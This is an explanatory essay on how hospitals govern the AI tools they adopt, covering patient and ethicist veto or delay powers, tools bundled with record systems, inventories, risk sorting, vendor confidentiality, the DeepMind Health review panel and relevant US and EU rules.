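Suppose five bodies must each approve a tool, and each wrongly blocks 1 sound tool in 20. About 77% of sound tools will pass all five, and adding a sixth veto with the same error rate lowers that to 74%. Delay can also harm patients. If an alert gets earlier help to 30 patients a year, holding it back for two months means that five patients don't get that help. If the alert does more harm than good, the delay protects patients, but the reviewers do not yet know which is the case.

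Vetoes can also make people too cautious. Workshop participants pointed out that staff who approve the use of data "have more to lose than they have to gain", since they bear the risk of a bad approval and get little credit for a good tool. A patient with a veto might be too cautious for the same reason.

Sharing power can also blur responsibility. Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* that it is unclear in the United States who should set the rules for medical AI, validate the models and pay when things go wrong. If a patient could have stopped a tool that later hurt someone, executives might be tempted to say that the patients had approved it. A hospital that gives patients a vote or a veto should therefore still name one executive accountable for the decision.

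A limited power to delay would avoid many of these problems. A patient representative or ethicist could delay a tool once, for up to 30 days, by giving written reasons. The committee could go ahead only after answering those reasons in writing. Urgent safety fixes would be exempt. The hospital could keep the full veto for decisions it cannot reverse, such as letting a vendor train its models on patients' records.

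### Tools that nobody brings to the committee

These powers don't help with a tool that nobody submits for review. UW Health's process, for example, starts with an intake form, but a new feature in software a hospital already owns needs no separate purchase and may not need a request either.

Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, told Tradeoffs that 79% of the hospitals using predictive models in late 2023 got them from the company that supplies their electronic health record. Hospitals seem to like this arrangement. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports a 2025 survey of 233 health systems in which three quarters preferred AI vendors whose products work with their current record system. Another 11% had no plans to invest in AI until it became available through that system. When AI comes with the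 record system, an administrator may be able to turn on a feature by changing a setting.

Updates can also change a tool the committee has already approved. Suppose a hospital approves an AI scribe that only writes notes, and the next version also suggests billing codes. Patients might pay more, which is a different ethical problem from a mistake in the notes. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals require vendors to highlight changes that may affect patient safety, and warn that a change may call for another review. A vendor could reasonably think, however, that billing codes do not affect safety. It might also replace the language model behind the scribe with a better one that no longer follows an instruction the panel asked for.

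Nong is more worried about AI in scheduling and billing than in diagnosis, because the FDA and hospitals' own lawyers and quality staff already watch clinical care. She said a model that refers patients to collection agencies faster "can result in really devastating financial consequences", even though it will not cause a missed case of sepsis. Affected patients may know only that their appointment was short or that nobody will answer the phone about a bill.

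Departments can buy tools from their own budgets, and staff can use a chatbot without buying anything. In the 2025 survey, 71% of health systems were at least piloting AI tools, but 88% used AI "in some form". Respondents often mentioned ChatGPT, transcription and chatbots. The gap suggests a good deal of use outside formal projects, though respondents may have understood the two questions differently.

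Patients cannot easily make up for these omissions by complaining. Joyce and colleagues note that patients and families are often the first to notice harm in hospitals, but clinical AI is largely invisible to them. If a software alert prompts a nurse to wake a patient at 3 a.m., the patient doesn't know about the software and will probably complain about the nurse. That complaint may never reach the people who can change the alert's threshold.

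### Inventories, budgets and staff

If a hospital kept a list of all its AI tools, with the purpose, intended users and accountable person for each, a patient panel could ask about tools that nobody had thought to show it. Joyce and colleagues recommend a central, searchable inventory and would require staff to register every clinical tool.

Few hospitals seem to enforce policies for tracking and approving their AI models. Advisory Board's *More hospitals are adopting AI. But do they have a governance strategy?* summarises a survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research in October and November 2025. In the survey, 29% said they had implemented and enforced policies on keeping an inventory of models, tracking their history and approving them. Another 48% were still drafting their AI policies. 22% could produce a complete audit trail for a regulator or insurer within 30 days, and the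 figure for small hospitals was 15%. The main obstacles were limited documentation from vendors (41%), incomplete tracking of data and model versions (37%) and confusion over whether IT, quality or compliance staff were responsible (33%).

The median hospital in the survey allocated 4.2% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety to AI governance and safety. Large systems allocated 6.8% and small hospitals 2.3%. Of a $2 million budget, 4.2% would be $84,000, which would not pay for many staff. About a quarter of respondents planned to raise the share by at least two percentage points.

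Black Book, a commercial research firm, used these results to recommend spending more on governance, which would benefit companies that sell model registries and monitoring software. It also reports that health systems with an AI governance council were twice as likely to get a return on their investment within 12 months. But well-run, wealthy systems are probably more likely both to have a council and to profit from AI, so the council may not be the cause. Even if the 182 leaders were a random sample, the 29% would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

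The survey of 233 health systems also has commercial interests behind it. The Healthcare Financial Management Association surveyed its members with Eliciting Insights, a strategy and market research firm, and companies selling AI would find the answers about preferred vendors useful. Chief financial officers answered the survey, and they may not know what happens on the wards. Of the systems surveyed, 70% reported some kind of AI governance, up from 41% in 2024, but more than 80% said they lacked the resources to identify, select and implement AI tools. More than a third of those already investing in AI had no formal data policy for it. An ethicist who joins one of these committees may find that staff don't have time to answer their questions.

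### Sorting tools by risk

Suppose a hospital gets 120 new tools, features and updates a year (an invented figure) and its patient representatives and ethicists can examine 12, about the pace Stanford planned. The choice of which 12 they examine may matter more than whether the patient representatives have a vote.

Joyce and colleagues describe Bryan Health, where a workgroup decides which proposals need a full review. In a full review, five smaller groups (clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics) each apply their own 12-question assessment, and the workgroup combines the answers into one risk profile. Because the workgroup screens proposals first, simple tools don't have to go through all 60 questions. But none of the five groups is specifically for ethics or patients, so a concern that only a patient would raise has no obvious place on the forms.

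*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, a September 2025 guidance document from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, also recommends that oversight depend on risk. It advises hospitals to consider how close a tool is to decisions about patient care and what could go wrong if it performs badly, and to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than those that only help with administration or paperwork.

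Focusing on clinical tools makes sense for accuracy testing, because an error in a sepsis model can kill someone, but it is a poor way to allocate patients' time. If Nong is right, a panel that sees only clinical tools will spend its year on the software that already gets the most scrutiny. It might never see a model for double-booking clinic slots, because that would count as administrative.

The hospital could choose tools for the panel better by asking whether each one could delay, refuse or raise the price of anyone's care. Members could also see the whole list of 120 tools and pick a few to review themselves. Finally, the hospital could check its sorting by holding a short discussion of 10 tools picked at random from the 108 that skipped full review. If patients would have seriously objected to 6 of those 108, the sample would have a 45% chance of including at least one of the 6. Over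 three similar years, the chance would rise to about 83%. The hospital would also learn roughly how often its sorting goes wrong, which it cannot learn from the 12 tools it had already marked as important.

### Confidential papers

Even when patient representatives and ethicists review a tool, they may lack the information they need. Vendors often treat test results, prices and model details as confidential, and an outside member's right to see these is less clear than an employee's. A panel that gets only a summary cannot tell whether the vendor tested the tool on patients like the hospital's own.

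Members can get access to the papers by signing a confidentiality agreement, as staff and contractors do, but a broad agreement could stop a patient from telling anyone that the hospital had ignored a warning. A narrower one could protect source code and prices while leaving members free to discuss risks to patients. The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so that is the best time to negotiate access to the test results for patient and ethics reviewers. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI suggest asking vendors at this stage how they tested a tool and checked it for bias. They also suggest a contractual right to audit vendors' use of data, but they don't specifically suggest access for patients.

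### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

One company, DeepMind Health, tried having a panel of reviewers with no confidentiality agreement. It was the medical arm of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014. The panel belonged to a company rather than a hospital, and the company's main clinical product, a mobile app called Streams, did not use AI at the time. Streams showed clinicians at the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, alerts from a standard NHS formula for detecting sudden kidney damage. But the panel's work is unusually easy to follow because it published two annual reports and the expert reviews behind them.

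DeepMind announced the panel in February 2016, when it launched DeepMind Health. A few months earlier, the Royal Free had transferred identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to DeepMind for testing Streams. *New Scientist* published a critical article about the arrangement in April 2016. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, not patients, had chosen the nine reviewers for their expertise and integrity, and he said he wanted people who would "yell at us". They included doctors and a former member of parliament, Julian Huppert, who became the chair.

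The first report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) sets out the panel's powers. Its members could speak to the press whenever they liked, choose what to investigate and hire outside experts without the company's approval. They had a budget of £50,000 a year and spent £59,315 in the first year. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. They could not stop or delay a project, and they had no role in reviewing the Royal Free.

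That last limit kept the panel from pursuing the most serious complaint. Its lawyers concluded that DeepMind had handled the records only on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law was a matter for the hospital, and the panel declined to comment further. The day before the panel's report came out, the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law. A hospital's own committee, by contrast, can question the hospital's staff but has little power over the vendor.

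The reviewers found practical problems. A security firm they hired found 11 weaknesses, 10 of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published the details. Usability specialists noticed that clinicians could not work the screen in surgical gloves. They recommended testing the app with the least able users in the worst conditions. They also thought a yes-or-no button asking "Will you see this person?" needed more work, and the company later replaced it with three options.

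In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) printed the company's replies beside many of the concerns from the year before, so readers can see what the company did about them. The company had kept publishing its contracts and had put so much work into involving patients that the panel called this its "most radical transformation". Other replies were weaker. When the panel asked the company to consider how its Streams app might affect the way hospitals judge their staff, the company answered that it had not designed the app for managing performance, but a hospital could still use the app's records to see how quickly each doctor responded.

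By then, the reviewers mainly worried about whether the company could keep its promises. They did not know how it planned to make money, and they asked whether it could refuse if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, told it to break a promise. They recommended finding ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leaders or a decision by its owners.

The panel also agreed to new terms. Members would get £6,157 a year, because unpaid work on this scale was not sustainable. They would give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members. These terms did not necessarily stop members from criticising the company, but they let it keep control over who could do so.

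On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that it was transferring DeepMind Health to Google. Research Professional News reported that this also ended the panel. The reviewers had warned that the owners might undo the company's commitments, which included the panel.

Huppert, in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, later called the results "a mixed bag". He thought the panel had improved the company but had not existed long enough to win the public's trust. Because the reviewers were not bound by confidentiality agreements, they could learn about DeepMind Health but not about plans at Alphabet, which required such agreements. They therefore knew least about the relationship between the two, which decided the panel's future. Neither of the groups that took over DeepMind Health's work set up an equivalent panel.

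A hospital could protect its patient panel a little better by requiring a board vote and a final public report before anyone can abolish it. The board could still abolish the panel, but it would have to explain its decision publicly.

### What outside rules require

A rule from outside the hospital would give these members more security. Federal rules in the US require outsiders on institutional review boards, but none appears to require a patient or an ethicist on a hospital's AI committee. The table separates what hospitals must do from what other bodies only recommend.

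| Rule or guidance | Duty on hospitals | Recommendation on patients or ethicists |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance (September 2025) | None | The governance team "could include" people with ethics expertise or who reflect patients' needs |
| Joint Commission certification (2026) | Standards only for hospitals that choose to apply | No separate area for patient or ethics membership |
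| National Academy of Medicine AI code of conduct | None | Involve the people whom AI affects |
| Massachusetts law on patient and family advisory councils | Have a council, at least half of it patients or relatives | No specific role in AI |
| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Certain organisations must assess the effects of certain high-risk tools on people's rights | Affected groups and independent experts could take part |

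A hospital could follow the September 2025 guidance without having a patient or an ethicist on its governance team. The expertise the guidance lists for the team includes "regulatory/ethical compliance", which a compliance lawyer could supply. It also lists "stakeholders reflecting the needs of impacted populations", with patients and caregivers among the examples, but an employee who works with patients might fit that description. The law firm Robinson Cole points out that the guidance is also not binding.

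Other parts of the guidance could help patients indirectly. It covers tools for scheduling, billing and insurance approvals as well as clinical tools. It also recommends that hospitals keep their boards informed about AI and its results, and set up channels for vendors to report changes to their models. A hospital that did all this would have fewer unreviewed tools, regardless of who sat on the committee.

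The Coalition for Health AI followed the guidance with detailed governance playbooks on May 27, 2026, according to CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026). The Joint Commission launched its certification the next week. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the certification's five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. The certification is voluntary and does not assess individual tools. Neither the certification nor the playbooks have a heading for patient membership, although the detailed governance standards could still cover it. Certification gives hospitals a new reason to organise their oversight, but no obvious one to recruit patients.

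The National Academy of Medicine, which advises the United States on health policy, has published a voluntary AI code of conduct. The code is intended as a "blueprint for building trust", according to a statement quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI Best Practices, Certification*. Its commitments include engaging the people AI affects. A patient could cite the code when asking for a committee seat, but could not enforce it.

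Massachusetts imposes a legal duty concerning hospital advisory councils, but not AI committees. The law has each council advise its hospital on matters that include quality improvement and institutional review boards. AI is not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive. A council could therefore ask to see its hospital's AI inventory under current law, though the hospital would not have to follow the council's advice.

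Article 27 of the EU AI Act has more force but covers only some hospital AI tools. It applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, which would include many hospitals. Before first using certain high-risk AI systems, they must assess who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. These systems include software that triages emergency patients or helps public authorities decide who is eligible for health care. Article 27 does not normally cover a deterioration alert that is high-risk because it is a medical device, since such alerts fall under a different part of the Act. A model that predicts missed appointments would probably not count as high-risk.

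The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the start of the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, hospitals will not have to give patients or ethicists a seat, because the suggestion to involve affected groups and independent experts appears only in the Act's non-binding preamble. Hospitals will, however, have to notify the national market surveillance authority of the results, so an official outside the hospital will have a record of the harms the hospital expected.
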